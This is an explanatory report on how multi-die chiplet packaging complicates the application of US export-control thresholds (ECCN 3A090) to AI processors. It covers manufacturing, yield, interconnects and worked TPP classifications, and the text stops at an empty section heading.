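# Chips and Chiplets: How Modular Packaging Complicates Export Control Definitions

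## What a chip is, and how the United States decides which chips need a licence

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries tiny switches called transistors and the wiring that connects them into computing circuits. The processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models hold tens of billions of transistors or more. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the more powerful ones to China. To find out whether a processor needs a licence, an exporter works out how much computing an "integrated circuit" can do and how much silicon it contains, then compares the results with thresholds in the regulations.

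Measuring a processor is straightforward when it is one piece of silicon. Many AI processors now consist of several pieces, or chiplets, which a manufacturer joins inside one component, and the pieces often come from different firms in different countries. Measuring one piece can give a different legal answer from measuring the whole component, so it matters which object counts as the integrated circuit and at what stage of manufacture it has to be measured.

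### From design to server

Nvidia, the American company whose processors fill most AI data centres, and its rival AMD design chips but own no factories to make them. Their engineers send a layout file with the shapes in every layer of the circuit to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs (the US regulations use the term "front-end fabricator"). TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, and Samsung runs advanced plants in South Korea. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, names SMIC as practically the only firm in China that might make advanced AI chips, such as those of the Chinese designer Huawei.

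The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Its machines take months to build up the circuit layer by layer, projecting each pattern onto the surface with light, etching material away and depositing more. The same circuit repeats across the wafer, and each copy is cut out as a die, a piece of silicon carrying a circuit. About 300 dies of 200 square millimetres fit on a wafer. Some never work, so technicians usually test them with fine electrical probes before a saw separates them.

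The contacts on a bare die are too small and too close together for an ordinary circuit board, so a packaging company mounts the die on a base that spreads out the connections, then encloses it. The finished component is called the package. In everyday speech, "chip" can mean either the die or the package, which becomes a problem when a legal threshold depends on the difference.

Specialist companies known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) do much of the world's chip packaging. The largest is ASE of Taiwan. Amkor is American but does most of its work in Asia, and JCET is Chinese. Foundries also package chips. TSMC packages many AI processors with a method it calls CoWoS, which places the processor die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply it with data quickly. CSIS describes this pairing as the basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips. Almost all HBM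 comes from three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. CSIS cites an estimate by the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. So even an AI processor with only one computing die usually contains silicon from at least two manufacturers.

After a final test, the packages go to a server maker. Large ones include Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro of the United States, with assembly plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. The server makers mount the packages on circuit boards, often eight AI processors to a server, and add ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The servers then go to the data centre operator.

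By this point the silicon may have crossed several borders, and information about it is not always passed along with it. The designer knows what the finished processor can do but may never handle it. The foundry knows exactly what die it made, but if another firm does the packaging, the foundry may have to rely on what the customer says about what else will go into the package.

### The licensing system

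The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These mainly cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military applications. Under *Part 736*, the chapter of the EAR on prohibited transactions, a company may ship without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. *Part 730*, an official overview, notes that only a relatively small percentage of exports and reexports need a licence application.

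A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The EAR apply to many reexports and to some transfers within a single foreign country, so they can cover a die that a Taiwanese company makes and a Malaysian plant packages. A foreign product falls under the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled US parts or software. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. This rule matters most for chips, since practically every advanced foundry depends on American machines. Washington used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, as CSIS recounts, and also applies it to Korean-made HBM.

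To find out whether a product needs a licence, an exporter first looks for it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical items, such as equipment and components, rather than software or technology. Goods that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but are not on the list are classified as EAR99. Exporters can find the right number by asking the manufacturer, requesting an official ruling from the Bureau of Industry and Security, or classifying the product themselves, which requires a technical understanding of it.

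Self-classification only works if the entries are precise, and BIS defends the length of its rules on that ground. It argues in Part 730 that detailed technical parameters give exporters objective criteria, whereas looser wording would leave them dependent on officials' interpretations. The defence is reasonable but assumes that everyone is measuring the same object.

For most entries, whether a chip needs a licence depends on both its classification and its destination, which the exporter checks against a chart of countries and reasons for control. BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose. Group D covers countries of concern, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A graphics processor that can be exported to Germany without a licence may therefore need one for China.

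Other controls depend on who receives the goods. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence, even items that anyone else in the same country could buy. It added 140 names in December 2024. Advanced chips also need a licence if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, as BIS confirmed in guidance described by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). An exporter would therefore need a licence to send these chips to a Vietnamese subsidiary of Huawei, which has its headquarters in China.

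An end-use control, by contrast, depends on what the buyer will do with the product. The newest one covers rented computing power. Since 2009 BIS had held that selling access to computers over a network was not an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully use processors in a foreign data centre even if it could not have bought them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The cut-off is an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12,000,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).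 That equals 2,500 processors at 4,800 each, the level at which a processor meets the strictest part of ECCN 3A090 on computing performance alone.

A licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. A licence requirement can come close to a ban, depending on how BIS reviews applications. For years BIS reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial". In a January 2026 rule, it moved Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips to case-by-case review, with conditions. One condition caps a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume it ships to customers for use in the United States. The regulations also contain licence exceptions, which let an exporter go ahead without an individual licence if it meets stated terms.

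### ECCN 3A090 and the rules since 2022

ECCN 3A090 covers the processors that do the heavy computing for AI, together with high-bandwidth memory. BIS created it to keep China from using such chips to modernise its military and surveillance systems, including by training AI models that could help design advanced weapons.

BIS created the entry in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The same rule introduced ECCN 4A090, for computers that contain the controlled chips, and new restrictions on equipment for making advanced semiconductors. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) disagreed but simplified the calculations in its October 2023 revision. That revision replaced the original performance test, which had also counted the speed of a chip's links to other chips,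 and extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to most of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to 3A090 as a separate paragraph. Until then, Chinese firms that could not buy an Nvidia processor could still buy the memory for processors of their own.

BIS issued two rules within two days in January 2025. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it. The other rule, which is still in effect, requires foundries and OSATs to presume that an advanced logic die is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise by one of the routes BIS allows.

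The latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Besides the data-centre control, it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, gives foundries and OSATs fewer ways to overcome the presumption, and adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American-owned recipients. The text uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the term. Morrison Foerster list no change to the performance thresholds in 3A090, the part of the system that chiplets complicate most.

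### One die or two

A hypothetical processor die measures 200 square millimetres, holds 18 billion transistors and is made with an advanced manufacturing process. It can perform 75 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance, or TPP, is 75 multiplied by the bit length of 16, which is 1,200.

The text of 3A090 that BIS printed in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains several combinations of thresholds, and none covers a processor with a TPP below 1,600. A package with one example die is therefore outside the entry. A package with two of these dies, sold for use in data centres, is covered under one combination if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by the area of advanced silicon) is at least 5.92.

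| | One die in the package | Two dies in the package | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Area of advanced silicon (mm²) | 200 | 400 | none |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.92 |
| Covered by 3A090? | No | Yes | |

The two-die package needs a licence for China; the one-die package, as far as 3A090 goes, does not. Each die has the same circuit, the same area and the same speed as before. Even the density is unchanged, since doubling the computing also doubled the silicon. Only the total moved, and it moved because somebody put two dies in one package. (Marketing matters as well: below a TPP of 4,800 the entry covers only chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, so the same package sold for desktop computers would escape.)

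If a foundry in Taiwan makes both dies and ships them to an OSAT in South Korea, which joins them, then judged on performance alone, two uncontrolled dies leave Taiwan and one controlled processor leaves South Korea. BIS wrote the foundry presumption with shipments like the one from Taiwan in mind, but the foundry can properly rebut it only if it knows, before the dies are packaged, how many will go into the package.

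## How chiplets differ from a single large die

A monolithic chip has all of a processor's logic on one die, and nobody can add computing power to it after it leaves the foundry. With chiplets, the finished processor's capabilities also depend on which dies the packaging company joins.

When a processor is split into chiplets, each chiplet needs extra circuits to exchange data with its neighbours, signals between dies use more energy than signals within one, and the pieces have to be assembled. Designers accept these drawbacks because die size is limited, and large dies become very expensive well before they reach the limit.

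### The reticle limit

A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting light through a patterned mask, called a reticle, onto one part of the wafer at a time. It can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, at once, which limits the size of an ordinary die. Manufacturers can stitch several exposures together, but that adds cost, and they mostly do it for the simple wiring layers underneath a processor.

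The largest AI processors have already reached the reticle limit. In *Reflecting on the 2026 Chiplet Summit*, Wong (2026) attributes the heavy use of chiplets in AI to money and this limit, and says Nvidia's Blackwell family would not exist in its present form without chiplets.

### Yield, and what splitting saves

A single flaw in one layer can ruin a die. The share of dies that work is the yield, and the simplest formula for it assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random:

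yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the average number of defects per unit area, A is the area of the die, and e is about 2.718. Suppose D is 0.1 defects per square centimetre, or 0.001 per square millimetre. A die of 800 square millimetres then has a yield of e^(−0.8), or 45%, and a die of 200 square millimetres has a yield of e^(−0.2), or 82%.

Four small dies also need room for the circuits that link them. WikiChip's *Chiplet*, an online reference entry, adds 10% to the area for these circuits, which makes each die 220 square millimetres and lowers its yield to 80%. The entry also gives a formula for how many dies fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer, where large rectangular dies leave more unused space at the edge.

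| | One die of 800 mm² | Four dies of 220 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon in each processor (mm²) | 800 | 880 |
| Yield of each die | 45% | 80% |
| Silicon used per working processor (mm²) | 1,780 | 1,100 |
| Dies per wafer | 58 | 261 |
| Working processors per wafer, before assembly losses | 26 | 52 |

Splitting the design into chiplets does not reduce the number of defects. The chance that four untested 200-square-millimetre dies all work is 0.82 to the fourth power, or 45%, the same as for a single 800-square-millimetre die. Testing the dies before assembly saves silicon, because the manufacturer discards 220 square millimetres for each defect instead of 800.

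The random-defect formula exaggerates the gain somewhat. Real defects tend to cluster, so several may land on a die that one would have ruined. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) uses a formula that allows for clustering. With a typical clustering factor of 2, the yields in the example become 51% and 81%, and splitting saves 31% of the silicon instead of 38%. Designers of large dies also build in spare units and switch off the faulty ones, so they can still use many dies that the formula counts as lost. Still, the saving can be large in practice. AMD engineers Loh and Swaminathan report in *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation* that the company built its first EPYC server processor from four eight-core dies, at a cost about 40% below that of a hypothetical single die.

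Assembly offsets part of the gain, because one bad connection can waste a whole package of good dies. If each connection succeeds 99.9999% of the time, all the connections in a package with 100,000 of them succeed about 90% of the time. Assembly yield also depends on which dies are paired. In one design modelled in *DT-MATCH* (2026), pairing dies by an optimisation method instead of at random raised the average assembly yield from 75.2% to 97.8% and reduced the cost of a working processor from $3,324 to $2,556.

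### How small a chiplet can usefully be

At some point, splitting a die further costs more than it saves. Graening, Pal and Gupta looked for that point in *Chiplets* by dividing an 800-square-millimetre design, on paper, into ever smaller equal pieces. Their model adds up the costs of silicon, link area, bonding machine time and assembly losses.

How much a chiplet design differs from a single large die depends heavily on how many wires must cross between chiplets. Engineers estimate this number with Rent's rule, in which the external connections a block needs rise as a power of the number of logic gates inside it. The exponent is lower for a processor with well-chosen boundaries than for "random logic", where almost anything may connect to anything else.

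For processor logic on a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, the cheapest chiplet size was 40 to 80 square millimetres. (Process names are labels for generations of technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers.) On the much older 40-nanometre process, the range was 50 to 150 square millimetres. For random logic, the best size was above 200 square millimetres on both processes, so only the largest designs would gain from splitting. Pieces much smaller than 40 square millimetres did not save money for either kind of logic, though Graening and colleagues expect faster and cheaper assembly to lower that limit.

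The 200-square-millimetre example die is therefore large by these standards. At 7 nanometres, cost alone could justify splitting an 800-square-millimetre processor into ten or twenty pieces. Because the minimum size is purely economic, a buyer who cannot legally get a large die may accept even smaller, less efficient pieces. So the economics of chiplets do little to prevent evasion of a rule that measures each die by itself.

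### How the dies are joined

Packaging companies can connect dies in several ways, which differ mainly in how closely they can space the connections. The distance from the centre of one contact to the centre of the next is called the pitch. Halving the pitch fits four times as many contacts into the same area.

The cheapest method places the dies side by side on an ordinary package substrate, a small multilayer circuit board made of organic material. The substrate's wires are relatively coarse, which limits bandwidth. Each link in AMD's early chiplet processors carried a few tens of gigabytes per second, which was enough to connect groups of processor cores but far too little for high-bandwidth memory.

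A silicon interposer is a thin slab of silicon that lies under the dies and carries only wiring. Foundry equipment makes its wires as fine as those on a chip, so thousands can run in parallel between a processor and its memory. Signals and power pass between the dies and the circuit board through vertical metal connections in the slab, called through-silicon vias. AMD's MI100 accelerator used an interposer to join one compute die to four memory stacks, with a peak memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. An interposer has to be larger than all the dies on it combined, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplets* puts the cost at up to $1,000 each, even though they are made on old 40- to 65-nanometre processes.

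A silicon bridge does the same job with much less silicon, because it sits only under the facing edges of two dies. The rest of each die connects directly to the substrate. Intel embeds its bridges in the substrate, while AMD places them on top of it. AMD used this method in the MI200 to connect two compute dies to eight memory stacks.

Dies can also be stacked. In the older form of stacking, tiny solder balls called microbumps join the dies, at pitches (centre-to-centre spacings) down to about 36 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The two polished surfaces first stick together, then heat fuses the copper pads of one die directly to those of the other. AMD's V-Cache, which adds a memory die to a processor die, uses hybrid bonding at a pitch of 9 micrometres. A quarter of the microbump pitch allows about 16 times as many connections in the same area,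 which is consistent with the more than fifteenfold gain in connection density that Swaminathan (2022) reports in *The next frontier*.

The best comparable figures are the design targets for links that follow UCIe, an industry standard for connecting chiplets. *UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Rea and Choudhary, 2025) lists these targets for three kinds of package. Interposers and bridges share a column because the same type of link runs over both. The last two rows are calculated from the targets. The final row assumes two square example dies that use one whole edge, or one whole face, for the link.

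| | Ordinary substrate | Silicon interposer or bridge | Hybrid-bonded stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (micrometres) | 100–130 | 25–55 | under 10 |
| Maximum length of link (mm) | 25 | 2 | close to zero |
| Top bandwidth per mm of die edge (GB/s) | 370 | 2,634 | does not apply |
| Top bandwidth per mm² (GB/s) | 192 | 1,646 | 4,000 at 9 micrometres |
| Energy per bit (picojoules) | 0.75 | 0.5 | under 0.05 |
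| Power to move 1 TB/s (watts) | 6 | 4 | under 0.4 |
| Ceiling between two example dies (TB/s) | 5 | 37 | 800 |

No real product would reach these ceilings, because the dies need most of their edges and faces for other things. The order of the methods is still clear, and stacking has the most room to improve. At a pitch of 1 micrometre, its target rises to about 300,000 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

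Wires within a single die still offer higher bandwidth, lower delay and lower energy use than links across a substrate. They need no contacts, powerful driver circuits or protection against static electricity during assembly. Hybrid bonding comes close to matching them. For example, the V-Cache die triples a processor's shared cache, the fast memory next to its cores, from 32 to 96 megabytes while adding only four clock cycles of delay.

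Links between packages perform far worse than links within one. According to a talk published by the storage industry association SNIA (2023), UCIe delivers 20 times the performance of connections between packages at one twentieth of the power. That figure comes from the standard's promoters, but AMD's engineers also put the difference in bandwidth at orders of magnitude. Two dies in one package can therefore work almost as one processor, which is much harder to achieve with two packages on a circuit board.

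### UCIe and the market for chiplets

If each company designs its own links, its chiplets connect only to each other. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is a standard meant to let chiplets from different companies work together, as USB did for computer accessories. It specifies the electrical connection between dies, a layer that checks for transmission errors, and the formats in which data travel. It also covers how chiplets load their start-up software and how they slow down together when one overheats.

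Ten companies founded the UCIe Consortium in March 2022, including Intel, AMD, TSMC and Samsung. Nvidia and China's Alibaba joined the board that August, and membership has since passed 150. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024), which anyone can download, lists the Chinese packaging company JCET and the Chinese memory maker ChangXin as members.

UCIe 4.0 appeared on 12 November 2026. Its main addition is a standard link between a compute die and a separate memory chiplet, which carries about 2.5 terabytes per second per millimetre of die edge, according to Peddie (2026), in *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets*. This would move the memory controller, the circuit that manages the memory, out of the compute die, so a designer could change the memory without redesigning the processor. A new low-power mode cuts the energy use of links by 30% to 80%, but only if the two dies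 come from similar process generations, share a power supply and sit within about 5 millimetres of each other. Even with a common standard, chiplets therefore work best together when designers plan the combination.

In practice, one company nearly always designs most or all of the chiplets in a package. At the Chiplet Summit in February 2026, most UCIe hardware on show consisted of evaluation systems, with production expected later in the year. Wong found that makers of AI processors buy their high-bandwidth memory from other firms, but that the remaining chiplets mostly come from a single source and use custom links. A year earlier, Eddie Ramirez of the chip designer Arm had said in a speech covered by EE Times' *Arm* (2025) that most new data-centre chips used chiplets, and that a single vendor designed all the chiplets in each.

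There is not yet an open market for advanced processors in which a company could pick compute dies from a catalogue and have them packaged with its own. This helps regulators for now, because the firm that designed a compute die usually knows which package it will go into. If chiplets became interchangeable, the firm might not know where its dies would end up.

### Current accelerators, die by die

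Heterogeneous integration combines dies that differ in function, manufacturing process or maker in one package. It is attractive largely because the parts of a processor do not benefit equally from newer manufacturing. Logic shrinks well, but cache shrinks less than it used to, and the circuits that drive signals out of the package hardly shrink at all. A working square millimetre also costs about four times as much at 7 nanometres as at 45. For its second EPYC generation, AMD therefore put the cores on eight 7-nanometre chiplets and the input/output circuits on one larger 12-nanometre die.

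Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell family, uses the simpler of two widely used designs for AI accelerators. It has two identical compute dies, each close to the reticle limit and made on TSMC's 4NP process. Together they hold 208 billion transistors. A link of 10 terabytes per second joins the dies, and software treats them as one processor. Each die also contains its own cache and input/output circuits, so there is no separate die for either. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each a little over 100 square millimetres, sit around the pair. TSMC assembles the package with a version of CoWoS that uses silicon bridges.

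AMD's MI300X divides the work much further. Eight compute dies sit on top of four larger dies, two on each, with hybrid bonds between the layers. The lower dies hold the memory controllers, the links to other packages and a total of 256 megabytes of cache. All four rest on a silicon interposer next to eight memory stacks.

| Processor | Die | Number | Area of each (mm²) | Process | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
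| Nvidia B200 | Compute, cache and input/output | 2 | near the 858 limit | 4NP | TSMC |
| AMD MI300X | Compute | 8 | about 115 | 5 nm | TSMC |
| AMD MI300X | Cache and input/output | 4 | about 370 | 6 nm | TSMC |

The MI300X has about 920 square millimetres of compute silicon and 1,480 of supporting silicon, not counting memory or the interposer. AMD's MI350 series of 2025 kept the stacked arrangement but moved the compute dies to a 3-nanometre process and merged the four lower dies into two, still made at 6 nanometres.

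Measuring a single die gives very different results for these designs. One of the B200's two dies is a powerful processor by itself. One MI300X compute die has an eighth of the package's computing power, and one of the dies beneath it has almost none, although it is three times as large.

### What matters for regulation

The same die can go into many products. AMD makes the MI300A by replacing two of the MI300X's eight compute dies with three dies of ordinary processor cores. Swaminathan describes such mixing as a main purpose of chiplets: a company can include more or fewer of a specialised die to suit each market, or pick out the fastest ones for its most expensive products. Even an inspector who knows everything about a die may be unable to tell which product it will go into.

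That choice can also come late. The function of a monolithic processor is complete when the designer sends the layout to the foundry, but as Patil (2026) points out in *System Architecture Beyond the Die With Advanced Packaging as the Scaling Factor*, the function of a chiplet-based processor is complete only after assembly and testing. In the meantime, the owner can store the finished dies and change the plan. Physical design sets some limits, because a die needs the right contacts in the right places. AMD, for example, planned for the V-Cache from the start of the processor's design.

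Companies can assemble dies somewhere other than where they were made. The UCIe Consortium advertises that companies can manufacture dies anywhere and assemble them anywhere. Many packaging companies can handle ordinary substrates, but fewer plants can do hybrid bonding, which needs equipment and cleanliness closer to a foundry's. China's capacity for advanced packaging matters because fewer plants can do this work.

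Finally, the dies in a package can come from different processes, and some of the silicon does no computing. An MI300X contains 5-nanometre and 6-nanometre logic, memory made on other processes, and an interposer with no transistors. The V-Cache package includes blank pieces of silicon that support the thinned processor die and carry away its heat. A package's silicon area, and therefore its ratio of computing power to area, depends on which of these pieces are counted.

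## Which object the rule measures: die, package or board

ECCN 3A090 covers integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units". To classify one, an exporter adds up the performance of every processing unit on the circuit. The entry doesn't define a processing unit, but this hardly matters, because the sum is the same whether an engineer counts two large units or two hundred small ones. The sum does depend on where the integrated circuit ends, because the exporter counts only what is inside that boundary.

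### Working out total processing performance

In the text of 3A090 that the Bureau of Industry and Security printed in February 2025, the formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, a step that neural networks repeat constantly. The formula contains a 2 because datasheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication, so a unit that multiplies 4-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers counts as 8-bit.

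The example die can do 75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which a datasheet would list as 150 trillion operations. Its TPP is 2 × 75 × 8, or 1,200. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, so its TPP is again 1,200. Many AI processors slow down in roughly this proportion as the numbers get longer, so their TPP is about the same at each bit length. If the TPP differs between bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest value.

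An exporter who takes a processor's speed from a datasheet without reading the technical notes can use the wrong figure. Manufacturers often advertise the speed for "sparse" data, where the processor skips some multiplications by zero. This can be twice the speed for dense data, which the formula uses. A brochure for the example die could advertise 300 trillion sparse 8-bit operations per second, and an exporter who put that number into the formula would wrongly get 2,400.

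Four combinations of thresholds bring a processor into the entry.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density (TPP per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Paragraph a is stricter than paragraph b. Data-centre processors in paragraph b can qualify for Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a licence exception for China and other D:5 countries. The exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

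One example die meets none of the four combinations on its own, but a package with two of these dies falls under a.2. A package with four has a TPP of 4,800, so it also falls under a.1, whatever its density.

### What "integrated circuit" covers

BIS did not define "integrated circuit" in 3A090. The entry refers to a note in 3A001.a, an older entry for general-purpose circuits, for examples. That note lists monolithic, hybrid, multichip, film-type, optical and three-dimensional integrated circuits, along with a microwave type. The list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. The EAR puts double quotation marks around terms it formally defines. In a correction, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) added missing quotation marks around some of the types in the note to match the Wassenaar style, but the words "integrated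 circuits" in 3A090 have no quotation marks.

The EAR definition of a monolithic integrated circuit, as reproduced by the IT Law Wiki, covers elements that are formed in or on a single piece of semiconductor, are "indivisibly associated", and perform the function of a circuit. A multichip integrated circuit is two or more monolithic circuits bonded to a common substrate. A three-dimensional integrated circuit consists of dies or layers with vertical connections that pass through a die, an interposer or another layer. The distinction between monolithic and multichip circuits is much older than AI accelerators, and the index to the *Export Administration Regulations* (2008) already lists the two types separately.

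Nvidia's B200, which has two compute dies in one package, is therefore an integrated circuit. Each die is also an integrated circuit, because the multichip definition describes a circuit made of other circuits. The note shows that an exporter can treat a multi-die package as one integrated circuit and add up all its dies, but it does not stop each die from being one too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses "integrated circuit" for both a die and the package that contains it. In 3A090, it measures the area of the "logic dies", in the plural, of one integrated circuit, and also mentions a co-packaged integrated circuit that contains a logic integrated circuit. The preamble to its January 2025 foundry rule describes a customer who orders an integrated circuit from a foundry, then has an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) build it into a packaged item that exceeds the 3A090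 thresholds. The rule calls the finished product a "final packaged IC".

The Bureau of Industry and Security specifies in its definitions that the density of memory chips is measured using the die's area for a monolithic die and the footprint for a package or stack. Paragraphs a and b of 3A090 contain no comparable instruction for computing performance.

The most workable reading is that an exporter classifies the object as it is when shipped. A loose die then counts as one circuit, and so does a package of four dies. The foundry presumption supports this reading. If a die already had the classification of the package it would end up in, BIS would have had less need for a special rule that makes foundries presume the stricter classification.

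### The step at which the classification changes

Under that reading, four example dies change classification when they are assembled into one package. The last column below does not account for the foundry presumption.

| Stage | Usual holder | TPP of each circuit | Classification on performance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished wafer, about 300 dies | Foundry | 1,200 | Outside 3A090 |
| Loose dies | Foundry or OSAT | 1,200 | Outside 3A090 |
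| One die bonded to the substrate | OSAT | 1,200 | Outside 3A090 |
| Two dies bonded | OSAT | 2,400 | 3A090.a.2 |
| Four dies bonded | OSAT | 4,800 | 3A090.a.1 and a.2 |
| Package mounted on a board | Server maker | 4,800 | Board falls under 4A090 or a ".z" entry |

A package's export control status can change when a bonding machine attaches the second die. At that point the package may have no lid or memory, and it has not had its final test. The multichip definition requires only that the dies be bonded to a common substrate, and the exporter can calculate total processing performance (TPP) without a working sample because it is a theoretical peak. An outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) that sends half-finished assemblies to another country for testing may therefore be shipping controlled goods.

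With TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") method, the change can come even earlier in packaging. Machines bond the dies to a wafer of interposers, then cut up the wafer and mount the pieces on package substrates. The bonded pieces could already be multichip circuits before the wafer is cut. In all these cases, the company that physically holds the goods may have to ask the designer for the TPP, because bonding dies does not require knowing how fast they compute.

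### Dies sold without a package

Suppose a trading company buys 10,000 loose example dies and ships them to a packaging plant in China. Each die has a TPP of 1,200, so it falls under 3A991.p rather than 3A090 and faces far fewer licence requirements. The presumption would apply if a foundry or an OSAT shipped the same dies, but BIS stated in the note to 3A090.a that it applies to nobody else. End-use controls or the Entity List could still block the shipment, depending on what the trader knows and who the buyer is.

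Most dies in leading accelerators are too powerful for this route. The figures below are the dense speeds that AMD and Nvidia publish, divided equally among the compute dies.

| Processor | Compute dies | TPP of each die | TPP of the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 2 | 3,064 | 6,128 |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 2,615 | 20,918 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 18,000 | 36,000 |

Each of these dies falls within 3A090 on its own, but which object is measured can still affect how strictly BIS treats the chip. An MI250X package falls under paragraph a because its total processing performance exceeds 4,800, while one of its dies, with a performance density of about 4.2, falls under paragraph b.

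The choice matters for the B200 under the licensing policy for China. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case review of certain commercially available products if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is also below a limit. The B200 package is well above the TPP limit, but a product with only one of its dies would be below it.

An MI300X compute die gets its data through the larger dies beneath it, so it cannot do useful work alone. The formula still uses the theoretical peak performance of the die's processing units, whether or not they have a supply of data. This would weaken a seller's argument that the die's usable performance is zero.

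A designer who wanted to keep each die outside 3A090 would have to plan for small dies from the start. Fourteen of the example dies have a combined TPP of 16,800, slightly more than the roughly 15,800 of Nvidia's H100. Their total area would be 2,800 square millimetres, compared with about 2,400 for the compute and supporting dies of an MI300X. A package of that size is feasible with current technology, but the designer would also have to provide the links and memory connections that make the dies useful together.

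### Disabled dies

If a manufacturer permanently disables one of the four dies in the example package, TPP falls from 4,800 to 3,600. The disabled die still counts toward the area, which includes all logic dies made with an advanced process, so density drops from 6.0 to 4.5. These changes move the package from paragraph a to paragraph b.

Nvidia has used the same principle within a single die. Its RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, above the 4,800 threshold. In December 2023, Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, which uses the same die design with 114 active processor blocks instead of 128, lowering the TPP to about 4,707.

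How the manufacturer disables the circuits may matter. The technical notes define the rate as the highest theoretically possible, but they also treat the highest rate claimed in the manufacturer's documents as that maximum. If the manufacturer has burned out a fuse on the die, the two rates are the same. If only software keeps a die switched off, the brochure may list a TPP of 3,600 while the hardware could reach 4,800. The notes do not resolve this conflict. An exporter would be wise to count any die that the buyer could switch back on, because otherwise a manufacturer could lower a processor's classification with a removable setting.

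### Wafers and wafer-scale processors

The American company Cerebras makes a processor from nearly a whole wafer. The processor measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 54 times the reticle limit, and has wiring across the strips where a saw would normally separate the dies. It is a single piece of silicon whose parts work as one circuit, so it fits the monolithic definition well. At the example die's TPP per square millimetre, a chip of that area would have a TPP of about 277,000.

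An ordinary wafer with 300 example dies has even more computing power, with a total TPP of 360,000, but no wires connect one die to the next. The dies share a piece of silicon but are not "indivisibly associated", since the manufacturer intends to cut them apart. Under a note in the Wassenaar list, countries should judge wafers whose function has been determined, finished or unfinished, against the same parameters as integrated circuits. The natural way to do that is circuit by circuit, which gives 300 circuits with a TPP of 1,200 each.

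A manufacturer can also build something close to a wafer-scale processor from separate dies. Tesla did this for its Dojo training computer by joining 25 tested dies in one large package. Under the multichip definition, the 25 dies count as one integrated circuit, so the exporter adds up their performance.

### Boards and servers

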